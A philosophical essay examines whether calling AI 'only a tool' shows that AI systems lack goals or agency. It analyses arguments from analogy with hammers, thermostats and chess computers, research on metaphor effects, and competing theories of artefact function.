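# Comparing AI systems with tools and other artefacts: what the comparison shows about agency

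## What it means to call AI a tool

The claim that artificial intelligence is "only a tool" compares AI systems with familiar artefacts such as hammers, toasters and calculators. It usually comes with a conclusion about agency, roughly the capacity to act as opposed to merely having effects. A hammer does nothing until someone swings it, and it has no aims. If an AI system is a tool in the same way, it should have no aims either. This comparison starts from a fact about made things and ends with a claim about agents, so it needs both the philosophy of technology and the philosophy of action.

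### The dispute between Harari and Margaryan

The historian Yuval Noah Harari is probably the best-known opponent of comparing AI to a tool. "AI is not a tool, it is an agent," he said on the American television programme *The Daily Show*. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) quotes the remark and calls it erroneous. Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School and a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote the reply, which the institute published in August 2025.

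Harari's reason is that AI can make decisions itself. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, he said that the owner of a printing press decides what to print and the owner of an atom bomb decides which city to bomb, but with AI the machine starts to make those decisions. In a talk at Davos in January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he described AI as a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or kill someone.

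Margaryan argues that deciding requires an agent, which acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct as it acts, and reflects on itself. She writes that machines currently can't do these things. She also sorts public talk about AI into three framings (competitor, collaborator, tool) and puts Harari's remark under the first. She rejects the collaborator framing because it implies that people and machines share agency. She instead treats AI as an advanced tool that "should remain firmly under human control".

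With the word "should", she is partly making a recommendation about how to build and govern AI. The recommendation may well be sound, but it isn't also evidence that AI systems are like hammers. Nobody has to argue for keeping a hammer under human control, and such advice is most useful when a system might otherwise do something its users did not want.

Harari and Margaryan also mean different things by "agent". Harari says in The Wall Street Journal's *'Sapiens' Author Yuval Noah Harari on the Promise and Peril of AI* that AI is an agent in the sense that it can "make decisions independently of us". This is a weak requirement, since a lottery machine also picks numbers independently of us. Margaryan requires self-reflection, which cats may lack, yet nobody concludes that cats are tools. Even if Harari is right that AI systems settle matters without human input and Margaryan is right that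 they lack self-reflection, we still wouldn't know whether they have goals.

### Artefact, tool, function, goal, agent

An artefact is a physical or digital object that people made on purpose, such as a claw hammer or a spreadsheet program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* divides the standard philosophical definition into three conditions: someone made the object intentionally, modified some material to make it, and had a purpose for it. The shavings from a woodcarver's knife fail the first condition. Some cases are borderline, such as a path that walkers wear into the ground without meaning to, but Harari and Margaryan agree that people made AI systems for a purpose.

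A tool is anything that someone uses as a means to an end. A pebble that holds down papers is a tool, although nobody made it. Some philosophers use the word more strictly. According to the encyclopedia, Randall Dipert would call the pebble an "instrument" and keep "tool" for things that people have modified for the job. People don't usually make this distinction in everyday English, where something is a tool because somebody is using it.

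A function is what an artefact or one of its parts is for. A toaster with a dead heating element still has the function of browning bread, which is why its owner calls it broken. Philosophers disagree about what gives the toaster that function: its designer's intention, the history of toasters, or its role in a kitchen.

A goal is an outcome around which a system organises its behaviour, so that the behaviour changes when conditions change but the outcome stays the same. For example, a migrating bird blown off course by a storm turns back towards its wintering ground. Goals differ from functions, although English uses "purpose" for both. An example from the philosopher Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* shows the difference. Correct arithmetic is a pocket calculator's function, but the calculator does not keep seeking out or maintaining any state, so describing correct arithmetic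 as its goal does not help anyone predict what it will do.

"Agent" is the hardest of the five terms because scholars use it for very different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins with a broad sense in which anything that has effects is an agent, including acid acting on metal. The standard sense in philosophy is far narrower and covers only beings that can act intentionally, which usually means acting for reasons. Some philosophers also recognise a minimal agency that requires no inner representations. For a comparison with hammers, the useful sense lies between the extremes: an agent is a system that selects its actions by what they will bring about. The encyclopedia's treatment of action notes that a cat stalking a bird acts in a sense in which a fire does not. A fire may spread to the curtains, but it does not select that direction in order to burn them.

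This sense is more demanding than Harari's. One of his examples is the software a bank uses to decide whether to grant a loan. Such a program may only compute a score from the application and compare it with a cut-off. No human makes the choice, so in his sense the program decides. But that procedure doesn't take into account what would follow from granting or refusing the loan, so the program is not an agent in the sense that separates the cat from the fire.

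### A role and a way of working

A thing is a tool because of how someone uses it and an agent because of how its behaviour comes about, so one thing can be both, as a guide dog is. A hammer in use is only a tool, a stray cat is only an agent, and a boulder on a hillside is neither.

Aristotle already counted people as instruments in the *Politics*. He wrote that a ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the look-out man. The pilot uses both to steer, but the look-out watches for rocks, shouts when he sees one, and presumably has goals of his own, such as getting home. Aristotle also imagined instruments that could do their own work, obeying or anticipating the will of others like the statues of Daedalus in Greek legend, and he still counted them as instruments. The passage is part of his account of slavery, in which the slave is a living possession. Slavery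 is a clear case of people being used as tools while having goals of their own.

Harari's own examples also suggest that something can be both a tool and an agent. At Davos he told the story, part history and part myth, of the British king Vortigern, who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. They won the war and then took over the country. The mercenaries were Vortigern's means to an end, but they also had minds of their own, which is why the plan went wrong. In September 2023, according to Fortune (2023), Harari introduced AI to a London audience as "the first tool in history" of its kind. His later slogan was that AI is an agent and not a tool, but he could have called it an agent without denying that it is a tool. Margaryan's title makes the opposite mistake, since showing that people use AI for their own purposes would not rule out its being an agent.

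Miroslav Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, comes closer to keeping both words. He places AI at the end of a history of technology that begins with simple extensions of the body, and argues that artificial neural networks break with earlier technology because they are partly autonomous, their workings are opaque, and nobody can reliably predict their outputs. He thinks this forces us to rethink what an instrument is. Opacity and unpredictability are weak evidence of agency, though, since the weather has both without being an agent.

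Some writers on AI, including Holden Karnofsky, reserve "tool" for software that only offers advice and leaves any action to the user. In this usage, "tool" describes how a system works, and a system can't be both a tool and an agent.

### Five conclusions that people draw

People who say that AI is only a tool rarely stop at the word. They go on to at least one of the following:

1. The system has no goals.
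2. Its users control it.
3. People bear all the responsibility for what it does.
4. It is morally neutral, and becomes good or bad only through use.
5. It has no moral status, meaning that it has no interests that count for its own sake.

Each of these claims needs its own argument. A comparison with hammers might support one without supporting the others, depending on which similarities the argument relies on. Even a strong supporter of the tool view can reject one of the claims. In *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025), Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist in Berlin, defends about as strong a tool view as one can find. He accepts that AI systems have no goals and that people are responsible for them, but he flatly denies that the systems are neutral.

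Rehak argues that AI systems carry out purposes that come from outside them, that they behave deterministically except where developers have deliberately added randomness, and that manufacturers and operators modify them when they fail. A system could fit this description and still have goals. A sheepdog, for example, tries to get the sheep through the gate even though the shepherd supplies the purpose of its work and corrects its mistakes. Similarly, a creature whose every move followed from its inputs could still choose its moves by their results. To find out whether a system has goals, one has to look at how it selects its behaviour.

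Control is a separate question from goals, because people can lose control of a thing that has none. Rehak attributes the crashes that high-frequency trading software caused in 2012 to complexity or error rather than intention. He is very likely right, but the traders had still lost control. The shepherd mostly does control his dog, even though it has goals. Control also depends on who the "users" are, since the person typing into a chatbot controls much less of it than the company that built it.

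People could bear all the responsibility for an AI system even if it did pursue goals. Philosophers ordinarily attribute moral agency, the kind that makes a being answerable for what it does, only to those who can reason about right and wrong. The philosopher of technology Brey (2014) notes that young children and animals do not qualify on this conception. Toddlers have goals, but they are not morally answerable for pursuing them. Rehak worries that talk of AI agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities that deploy the systems. That is a good reason to be careful about blame, but it is little evidence of how the systems work.

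The claim that tools are neutral fails for reasons that have nothing to do with agency. Rehak's example is predictive policing, software that tells police where to expect crime. In some deployments, fewer than one prediction in a hundred was accurate. In others, the software reproduced racism by disproportionately flagging black neighbourhoods. This bias was present before any officer chose how to use the output, and explaining it doesn't require supposing that the software wanted anything.

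Calling an AI system a tool, or denying that it is one, does not settle its moral status. A carthorse is used to move carts and can suffer while doing so. Harari insists that AI systems are agents, but he also says that there is "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything" and that they are obviously not persons. Dung treats it as an open question whether and how agency can contribute to moral status.

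### Language models and language model agents

Most of the current argument is about language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Rehak explains that the system produces a reply by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text, and running the longer text through the model again, repeating until the reply is complete.

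Developers set the weights by training. In the first stage the network works through an enormous body of text and, at each position, predicts the token that comes next. Write $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ for the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the token actually found at position $t$, given everything before it. Training looks for weights that make this sum small:

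$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The sum is large when the network gave low probability to what the text contained. An algorithm works out which way to shift each weight to reduce the sum, shifts them all slightly, and repeats this with more text.

A network trained only this way continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good replies, and then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model produces replies, a scoring process rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated replies more likely. The ratings may come from people, from a second model trained to imitate people's ratings, or from an automatic check such as whether a piece of code runs.

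Rehak gives a common description of these systems' output, calling it a variation on a statistical average of the texts they learned from. This describes the first stage of training well but is less accurate for the later reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated replies more likely whether or not they resemble anything in the original texts. Although reinforcement learning selects replies by their results, the finished model doesn't necessarily choose its words that way, and may only have acquired tendencies that led to high ratings during training.

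A language model by itself only produces text and then stops, so Dung finds that it lacks even minimal "efficacy", his term for affecting the world without someone else stepping in. To change this, developers put the model in a loop, and the result is called a language model agent. Suppose the task is to repair a program that fails one of its tests. Ordinary software gives the model the task and a list of permitted actions, such as opening a file, editing it or running the test. The model writes a request for one of these actions. The software carries it out and adds the result, perhaps an error message, to the model's text, and the model uses that result in writing its next request. The loop runs until the model reports that it has finished or the software reaches a limit.

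The same weights can be used in a chatbot or in a loop where the model's output changes something and the model then receives the result. Developers call the model and loop together an "agent" because of how they have built the system, but that label doesn't establish that the system selects its actions based on what they will bring about. A system that corrects its edit after reading an error message might be selecting the correction for its effect, or it might be following a pattern it learned from many similar repairs.

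## How the comparison with everyday devices works as an argument

People who compare an AI system with a hammer know that the two differ in countless ways. They want to carry one fact about hammers over to AI, namely that hammers have no goals. Written out, their reasoning goes like this:

1. A hammer has certain features, F.
2. A hammer has no goals.
3. An AI system also has F.
4. So an AI system has no goals.

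This is an argument from analogy, with the hammer as its source and the AI system as its target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the premises of such an argument usually support its conclusion without guaranteeing it. The support can be considerable. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds chemically similar in structure to morphine. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might also dull pain, and tests on animals and eventually people showed that he was right.

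Counting similarities is an unreliable way to judge an analogy, because many of them are irrelevant to the conclusion. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless we know it to be irrelevant. The encyclopedia takes an example of an irrelevant resemblance from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Having the same colour, among swans, follows the same logical rules as being congruent, among line segments: everything matches itself, matching works in both directions, and two things that match a third match each other. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but the shared rules give us no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

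### The link between the shared features and the conclusion

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test. She set out an analogy as two columns, one listing the features of the source and the other those of the target. Similarities run across the columns, and connections between a thing's own features run down them. Hesse's causal condition requires that the features the source shares with the target be causally related, in the source, to the feature that the argument carries over.

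Requiring a causal link rules out too much, as the encyclopedia points out. Mathematicians use analogies although numbers and shapes don't cause anything. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory and guessed that lightning, too, would be drawn to metal points. He knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and the attraction to metal points.

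Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows other kinds of connection and has two requirements. The first, prior association, is that the shared features must be clearly connected in the source to the feature carried over. The second, potential for generalization, is that there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. Schaumann's guess does well on both requirements, because a drug's chemical structure affects what it does in the body, and a mouse given meperidine is not importantly different from a mouse given morphine.

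In the hammer argument, F therefore has to help explain why a hammer has no goals. One way to check this is to look for something that has both F and goals. A single such case shows that F alone doesn't rule out goals, although F might still make them less likely.

### Five features that hammers and AI systems share

**People made it.** This is probably the oldest candidate explanation. Crul (2023), in *The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse*, traces the idea that artefacts have no purpose of their own to Aristotle, who thought that natural things contain their own principle of movement while an artefact has its origin in a maker. But in 1996, researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland intentionally produced Dolly, a cloned sheep, for research by putting the nucleus of an udder cell into an emptied egg. Dolly arguably met all three conditions in the standard definition of an artefact,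 yet she still went looking for food when she was hungry. One could rightly reply that the researchers copied a sheep and never designed its hunger, but then the explanation lies in how Dolly's body works and where its workings came from, not in the mere fact that people made her.

**The system works by physical mechanism.** People often say that a language model is "only" multiplying numbers on a chip. In the same sense, a cat's brain is only passing charged particles across membranes, yet the cat still stalks birds. Someone who believes that minds are not physical can insist that the cat has something extra, but that requires an argument about minds, which a comparison with hammers doesn't provide.

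**It is idle until someone starts it.** Crul describes the ideal tool as one that stays exactly where we leave it and that we can power down at will. A chatbot likewise computes no reply until a message arrives. What matters is how a system behaves once it is active, although this candidate looks more promising than the others because a thing that never starts anything seems to want nothing. The North American wood frog, for example, can spend the winter partly frozen, without a heartbeat, and after the thaw it heads for a pond to breed. The frozen frog pursues nothing, and neither does a language model that isn't running. A language model agent may take hundreds of steps after a single instruction, and its need for that instruction reveals very little about how it chose those steps.

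Everyday devices have owners, but being owned doesn't show that a thing lacks goals, because ownership can change without any change in the thing. A stray cat still has its goals after a family adopts it, and a hammer doesn't acquire any when its owner abandons it on a beach. The slaves in Aristotle's *Politics* are the clearest counterexample, since they were owned and had goals of their own.

**People use it for their own ends.** The shepherd's dog is a counterexample, and so are the mercenaries in the story of Vortigern.

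This last feature has some connection with a narrower conclusion. "It has no goals of its own" can mean that a thing has no goals at all, or that it has only goals other people gave it. A system that only pursued its users' ends would have goals, but none of its own in the narrower sense. People who use the phrase often shift from one meaning to the other. Being used is not enough to establish even the narrower conclusion, because the mercenaries were used and also had plans of their own.

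### Why a hammer has no goals

A defender of the comparison can make the weaker claim that a new artefact probably lacks goals, because nearly everything people have made lacks them. This is a reasonable assumption if we know nothing else about the artefact, but it counts for little once we can examine how the artefact works. Before 1877, no artefact had recorded a human voice and played it back. Someone who concluded from this that Edison's phonograph couldn't do so would have been ignoring how its needle and tinfoil worked.

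A hammer presumably lacks goals because it has no way of adjusting anything towards an outcome. Nothing in it registers where the nail is, and nothing in it could alter the swing if the nail moved. This feature easily passes Hesse's test and the first half of Bartha's.

It also makes the third premise much harder to defend. That premise now has to be that an AI system, like a hammer, has nothing in it that registers results and adjusts to them. But a language model agent does receive the results of its actions, and it is an open question whether it selects its next action because of the effect that action will have. Answering that question requires studying the AI system itself, and the comparison with a hammer doesn't help.

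The argument works only if AI systems share with hammers a feature that explains why hammers have no goals. The features they obviously share, such as having an owner, don't explain this, and it isn't obvious that AI systems have any feature that does.

### From the hammer to the chess computer

People also compare AI with more complicated devices. The table below compares six of them with a language model agent. The last column gives the lesson that someone who thinks of AI as a tool would typically draw.

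| Device | What it shares with a language model agent | What it lacks | What speakers infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | People made it, own it and use it | Any response to its surroundings | AI is neutral and its user is in charge |
| Toaster with a timer | It finishes a job by itself once someone starts it | Any check on how the job is going | A machine can do things without wanting anything |
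| Calculator | It turns typed input into useful output | Any effect on the world that it then takes into account | Right answers require no goals |
| Thermostat | The results of its actions affect what it does next | More than one or two possible actions | Talk of what a machine "wants" is a figure of speech |
| Route planner | It works out many steps towards an end that the user chose, and revises them after a missed turning | Any means of carrying out the steps | All the goals belong to the user |
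| Chess computer | It makes a series of moves, each in response to a changed situation | Any action outside the game | Skill at reaching an end doesn't require caring about it |

The features that the hammer, the toaster and the calculator share with a language model agent don't show whether the agent has goals. The other three devices are more relevant. The thermostat's feedback is connected with having goals, because a thing can adjust towards an outcome only if the outcome somehow affects it. A typical chess program goes further by trying out moves in memory, working through the replies and picking the move that leads to the best positions it found.

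It is hard to argue from everyday devices that AI systems lack goals, because the devices that resemble AI systems in relevant ways are also the ones whose lack of goals is disputed. Everyone accepts that a hammer has no goals, but its similarities to AI systems are irrelevant to the question. A chess computer is similar in relevant ways, but philosophers disagree about whether it has goals, so the argument can't assume that it has none. Some philosophers use the same devices to argue for the opposite conclusion. They reason that if a thermostat pursues a temperature, then a much more flexible machine surely pursues something.

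The reverse argument also has a gap. Programmers wrote the chess computer's search through future positions into its code, where anyone can read it, but nobody wrote a comparable search into a language model. Whether training produced anything that serves the same function is an empirical question. One could therefore consistently hold that a chess computer selects its moves by their results and that a language model agent doesn't select its actions that way.

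One of the common textbook guidelines listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that several analogies supporting the same conclusion are stronger than one. But this only helps if each analogy offers some support to begin with, so adding a screwdriver and a spoon to the comparison with a hammer wouldn't strengthen the argument.

### Employees and dogs

Opponents of the tool view also use comparisons. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and collected 11,790 valid answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They grouped most of the answers into twenty clusters. About 10% of answers compared AI with a tool, such as a calculator, a hammer or a Swiss Army knife, another 10% with a brain, 8% with an assistant or employee, and 2% with an animal.

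An employee and a language model agent both take instructions in ordinary language, work through a task and report back. Employees have goals, but taking instructions and filing reports don't explain why, since a payroll program does both. The comparison is stronger if the shared feature is the ability to find another way to the same result when the usual method fails, as a good employee does. This is close to what having a goal means, so it has the kind of link to the conclusion that Bartha asks for. Still, an observer who has seen only a few tasks may not be able to tell this ability from a large stock of learned responses.

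People who compare AI systems to dogs usually have training by reward in mind. One of the people Cheng and colleagues surveyed wrote that AI is like teaching a dog tricks and rewarding it for doing well. Reinforcement learning does resemble this, but a biscuit works as a reward because the dog wanted biscuits before the training began, whereas reinforcement learning works whether or not the network wants anything. Training might still produce a system with goals, just as a dog may come to fetch its lead in order to get a walk. Someone would have to show this separately, since the word "reward" doesn't establish it.

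In *Just a metatool?*, Jon Dron, who works on learning and technology at Athabasca University in Canada, strictly defines a tool as something that an agent does something with in order to affect something else. A dish sponge fits this definition, but he calls a dishwasher an appliance because the machine organises the washing. Similarly, he counts a shepherd's commands as tools, but not the sheepdog. He considers call-centre workers who follow a script to be more like appliances, and the script may be the tool. Dron thinks systems such as ChatGPT are closer to the dog than to the sponge, since users supply the prompts and the system does the work, often with software tools of its own.

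But Dron also holds that these systems act on their users' intentions and not on their own, and he tells a commenter that dogs, unlike AI systems, have wants and drives. He may be right, but he offers little argument for this claim, which the comparison was supposed to help us assess. His classification depends on who organises the work, so it can show that an AI system is unlike a sponge without showing whether the system has goals.

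### A hammer with a subscription

Listing differences can mislead as easily as listing similarities. Axbom's (2023) satirical poster *If a hammer was like AI* responds to people who say that AI is no different from a hammer. His imaginary hammer copies the designs of existing buildings without consent. It tends to hit the thumbs of Black and Brown people, and it uses about a hundred times more energy than other ways of doing the job, a figure that Axbom admits is deliberately provocative. Low-paid moderators watch filth and violence around the clock to keep people from misusing it. Nobody can own the hammer, though anyone can take out a perpetual subscription to it.

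Most of these are satirical versions of real differences between AI systems and hammers, and nearly all are irrelevant to whether AI systems have goals. Selling a hammer by subscription, for example, would not bring it any closer to having goals. Axbom writes that the hammer's bias doesn't mean it has a mind, and compares it with a soap dispenser whose sensor fails to detect dark skin because of how the manufacturer built it. He even accepts that AI is a tool, but he objects to the word "just", which he thinks people use to avoid accountability. So the poster works well against the claims that AI is neutral and that only its users are responsible for the results, but it doesn't challenge the claim about goals.

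One item might be an exception. Axbom's hammer estimates the user's aim, tends to miss the nail and pushes for a different design, often without the user noticing. He is concerned here that people can't see how automated systems reach their decisions. But if a hammer altered the swing because of where the blow would land, it would differ from an ordinary hammer in a way relevant to agency.

### Whether the choice of metaphor changes what people think

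Comparing AI with a hammer might still be persuasive, even if it gives little support to the conclusion. In *Generative AI is not just a tool for learning*, Garvey (2026) argues that thinking of AI as a tool leads people to see it as neutral and controllable and to hold the user responsible. He bases this partly on a well-known psychology study about crime, but the later history of that research is less encouraging than his account suggests.

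In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. In one version crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and in the other it was "a virus infecting" it. Later verbs matched the metaphor, but the statistics were identical. Asked what Addison should do, 74% of students who read the beast version proposed more policing and punishment, compared with 56% of those who read the virus version. The rest favoured social reform. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as an influence on their answer.

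In a second experiment, with 253 people online, the versions differed by one word, and the figures were 71% and 54%. The effect disappeared when participants merely thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. In further experiments, participants chose which aspect of the problem to investigate. The metaphor affected their choice when it opened the report but not when it came in the last sentence, which suggests it works by shaping how people understand what follows. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same two psychologists reported that the metaphors influenced even people who couldn't remember them.

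In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English. They added a neutral version of the report that called crime "a problem" instead of a beast or a virus. Because the rest of the report contained phrases that fit both metaphors, such as "defense systems have weakened", they also wrote a version without them. In two of the experiments they measured people's preferences both before and after reading. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word introduced it. The first three experiments had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so the researchers made the fourth one larger, and it also found no effect.

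Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied with *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They argued that the disagreement arose from how one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, was classified. Americans who rated this policy in 2011 gave it an average of 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). By 2014 the average was 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky pooled the relevant data from the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues with new data of their own and counted neighbourhood watch as reform. Enforcement was then chosen by 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group. When neighbourhood watch was counted as enforcement, as before, the beast group chose enforcement less often than the virus group.

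The result is fragile because it changes direction when researchers reclassify one answer, even though they had independent ratings to justify the change. Their next experiment is more convincing because it left out the ambiguous option and made 521 people choose between street patrols and educational reform. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group, a gap of under eight percentage points. The original paper had claimed that a metaphor could shift opinion by more than the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but in this experiment the gap between the parties was about 22 points.

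A small effect of metaphor on judgements about crime is therefore plausible, but these experiments weren't about AI. The closest evidence on AI comes from Cheng and colleagues, who also asked participants how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Age, gender, ethnicity, survey month and frequency of use explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness. Knowing which of the twenty metaphors a person had chosen added three percentage points for trust and two for willingness. Scores for how warm, competent and human-like each metaphor made AI seem added another six and five points. The strongest links were with "god", "brain" and "thief". The researchers warn that their data can't show causation, and participants always gave their metaphor before answering the questions about trust. People who call AI a friend may trust it because of the comparison,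 or may have chosen the comparison because they already trusted it.

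## Where an artefact's function comes from and whether it persists

People who call AI a tool often add that any purpose it has comes from whoever makes or uses it. Philosophers have mostly worked out this idea with much simpler objects. Manufacturers make flat-bladed screwdrivers for turning screws, for example, but plenty of people also use them to open paint tins. Is opening tins one of the screwdriver's functions, or just something it can do?

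A theory of function has to separate what a thing is for from everything else it does. Artiga's example in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* is a laptop fan, which cools the computer and also makes a noise, although only the cooling is its function. He thinks a good theory should also explain how a fan can fail at its function, and why people make fans at all. Artefacts raise two further problems. The first zip had a function, although there had never been a zip before. A thing can also have a function that nothing of its kind has ever been able to perform, which Beth Preston calls a "phantom function". Examples are the nazar, an eye-shaped amulet that people wear against the evil eye, and the time machine that Ali Razeghi claimed to have invented in 2013. Newspapers doubted that the machine worked, but they generally didn't question what it was for.

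### The designer's intention

An object's physical structure doesn't determine its function. *Artifacts and Their Functions* (2018) describes a traveller exploring a planet who finds two objects, far apart, that she can't distinguish even after very detailed analysis. If one community made its object to turn screws and the other to open tins, she couldn't learn this by studying the metal further.

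The most obvious thing to add is the maker's intention. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, holds that artefacts have intended functions by definition. On this view, the screwdriver is for turning screws because its designer intended it to turn them, which philosophers call its design function. Opening a tin is at most a "use function". Toyoshima and Jansen, in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, use the same example to illustrate the distinction between design and use functions. If the blade slips off the lid, the screwdriver hasn't malfunctioned.

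New inventions and phantom functions are easy cases for this account. Gideon Sundback intended his first zip to join two edges of cloth, so that was its function even if the prototype jammed. People make the nazar to protect against the evil eye, so protection is its function whether or not the evil eye exists.

Intentions and functions don't match very well. Artiga points out that a totem pole may strengthen a group's sense of identity without anyone in the group intending this. Sociologists call such an effect a latent function, but someone who believes that functions come from intentions would have to call it a useful side effect. Makers also intend many things that we wouldn't count as functions. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, note that a company may produce mobile phones to enlarge its share of the market, but this doesn't put the phones in a category of "market-share-enlargers"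 with cars and laptops that other companies produced for the same reason.

An artefact's function can also change after it is made. Manufacturers originally sold aspirin as a painkiller, but many people now take a low daily dose to prevent blood clots. If the maker's original intention fixed the function, preventing clots could never become one of aspirin's functions, however many doctors prescribed it for that.

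### Use plans

Houkes and Vermaas therefore begin with what users do. A use plan is a series of considered actions that someone takes to reach a goal, and that involves handling objects. The plan for a paint tin is to push the blade under the rim of the lid, press down on the handle, move a little way round and repeat until the lid comes loose. On their theory, a person is justified in treating a capacity of an object as its function, relative to such a plan, when three conditions hold:

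1. She believes that the object has the capacity, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of it.
2. She can justify these beliefs.
3. She designed the plan and told other people about it, or she learned it from others along with the assurance that its designer held these beliefs.

Opening tins can meet all three conditions. People know that a long handle gives leverage, and they pass the trick on. Opening tins is therefore a function of the screwdriver relative to this plan. Houkes and Vermaas add that societies privilege some plans over others, usually because recognised designers drew them up. On their account, a screwdriver is therefore not a paint-tin opener, even though people occasionally use it as one. Baker would agree, but on the use-plan account the answer could change. If manufacturers began to print instructions for opening tins on the packaging, opening tins would presumably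 become a proper use of the screwdriver.

The drawback of this flexibility is that what a thing is depends on the plan for using it. Houkes and Vermaas say that the Rhine is properly a cooling agent for industry in some places and swimming water in others. A definition based only on plans would also count as artefacts the planets that space engineers use to accelerate probes and the taxi drivers that travellers use to reach their hotels. Houkes and Vermaas avoid this by requiring that someone intentionally produced the object, though they admit that philosophers don't yet have a satisfactory analysis of production. Even with this requirement, whether an aspirin tablet is a painkiller or a blood thinner depends on why someone takes it.

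New inventions cause no difficulty here, because the inventor of the zip, for example, can explain how to use the first one. Phantom functions are harder. The wearer of a nazar would have to justify her belief that it can protect her, and whether she can depends on how strong a justification we require.

### Selected effects

Biologists also attribute functions to things nobody designed, such as the heart. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that a thing's function is the past effect that explains why there are more things like it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. Artiga describes how philosophers have extended this idea to artefacts. The stone points that early hunters fixed to their weapons probably had the function of killing animals, since people seem to have kept copying them because of that effect.

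On the selected-effect account, a screwdriver's function is to turn screws, because toolmakers kept copying screwdrivers that turned screws. However often people open tins with screwdrivers, opening tins is a function only if success at it has helped keep screwdrivers in production. Whether it has depends on the history of screwdrivers, and can't be determined from the designer's intentions alone.

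Sundback's first zip had no such history. Millikan replies that a new item can have a derived function, which it gets from whatever produced it. People's ability to form and carry out intentions has a history of its own, so the zip can get its function from Sundback's intention. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that critics commonly misunderstand this part of Millikan's theory, and that every selected-effects theory needs it. Roloff is probably right that the theory can account for new items in this way. For artefacts, however, the reply uses the designer's intention to explain much of what history was supposed to explain.

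Phantom functions are a harder problem. People hang feng shui mirrors to deflect an energy called qi. No mirror has ever deflected qi, so that effect can't be why people copied them. Preston concluded that such cases refute the theory, while *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function* defends it. One possible defence is that the mirrors spread because they put their owners at ease. But then their function is to reassure, and an owner who bought one to deflect qi is wrong about what her mirror is for. That may be acceptable for mirrors, but the defence doesn't help with Razeghi's time machine, which has no history of copying.

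Preston later proposed a criterion that lets phantom functions count as proper functions, which set a standard a thing can fail to meet. Holm (2017), in *The Problem of Phantom Functions*, replies that her criterion can't explain this standard and that it conflicts with what she says about how copies of a new prototype get their functions.

### Causal role

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed an account of function that ignores history and intentions. A part's function is what it contributes to the ability of the system we are trying to explain. A decorator with a brush, a sealed tin of paint and a screwdriver can paint a wall partly because the screwdriver opens the tin. Opening tins is as much the screwdriver's function in this system as turning screws is in a joiner's workshop.

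The causal-role account makes it hard to exclude any effect as a function. If the hum of a laptop fan helps somebody to fall asleep, the hum has a function too. Artiga also objects that the account leaves no room for failure. A screwdriver with a snapped blade contributes nothing, so it has no causal-role function that it could fail to perform. Yet its owner would call it broken, which assumes that it is still for something. Amulets have no protective function on this account either, since they never protect anyone.

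Preston's pluralism combines the last two accounts. An artefact can have one kind of function because of its history and another because of what it currently contributes. The snapped screwdriver still has the historical function of turning screws, and it also has the causal-role function of opening tins. Artiga objects that amulets have neither kind of function, and that on this view an ordinary hammer has two functions, both of which are driving nails. The objection about amulets is a real difficulty. The one about hammers seems less serious, because one function helps to explain why there are hammers and the other helps to explain how a particular shed got built.

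Artiga prefers a single definition. An effect is a paradigm case of an artefact's function when people have reproduced things of that type partly because of the effect, and someone with control over the object designs, produces or intends to use it for that effect. A screwdriver's use for turning screws meets both conditions. Its use for opening tins meets only the second, so it isn't a paradigm case unless it has also influenced which screwdrivers people copy. Toyoshima, Barton and Koslicki, by contrast, argue in *Artifactual Functions* that the term "artefact function" can refer to at least two kinds of property.

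It may be better to ask which sense of "function" a speaker needs than to decide which sense is correct. Someone returning a faulty screwdriver to the shop needs its design function, while someone explaining how a decorator opened a tin with one needs its causal role. The same choice arises when people say what a piece of software is for.

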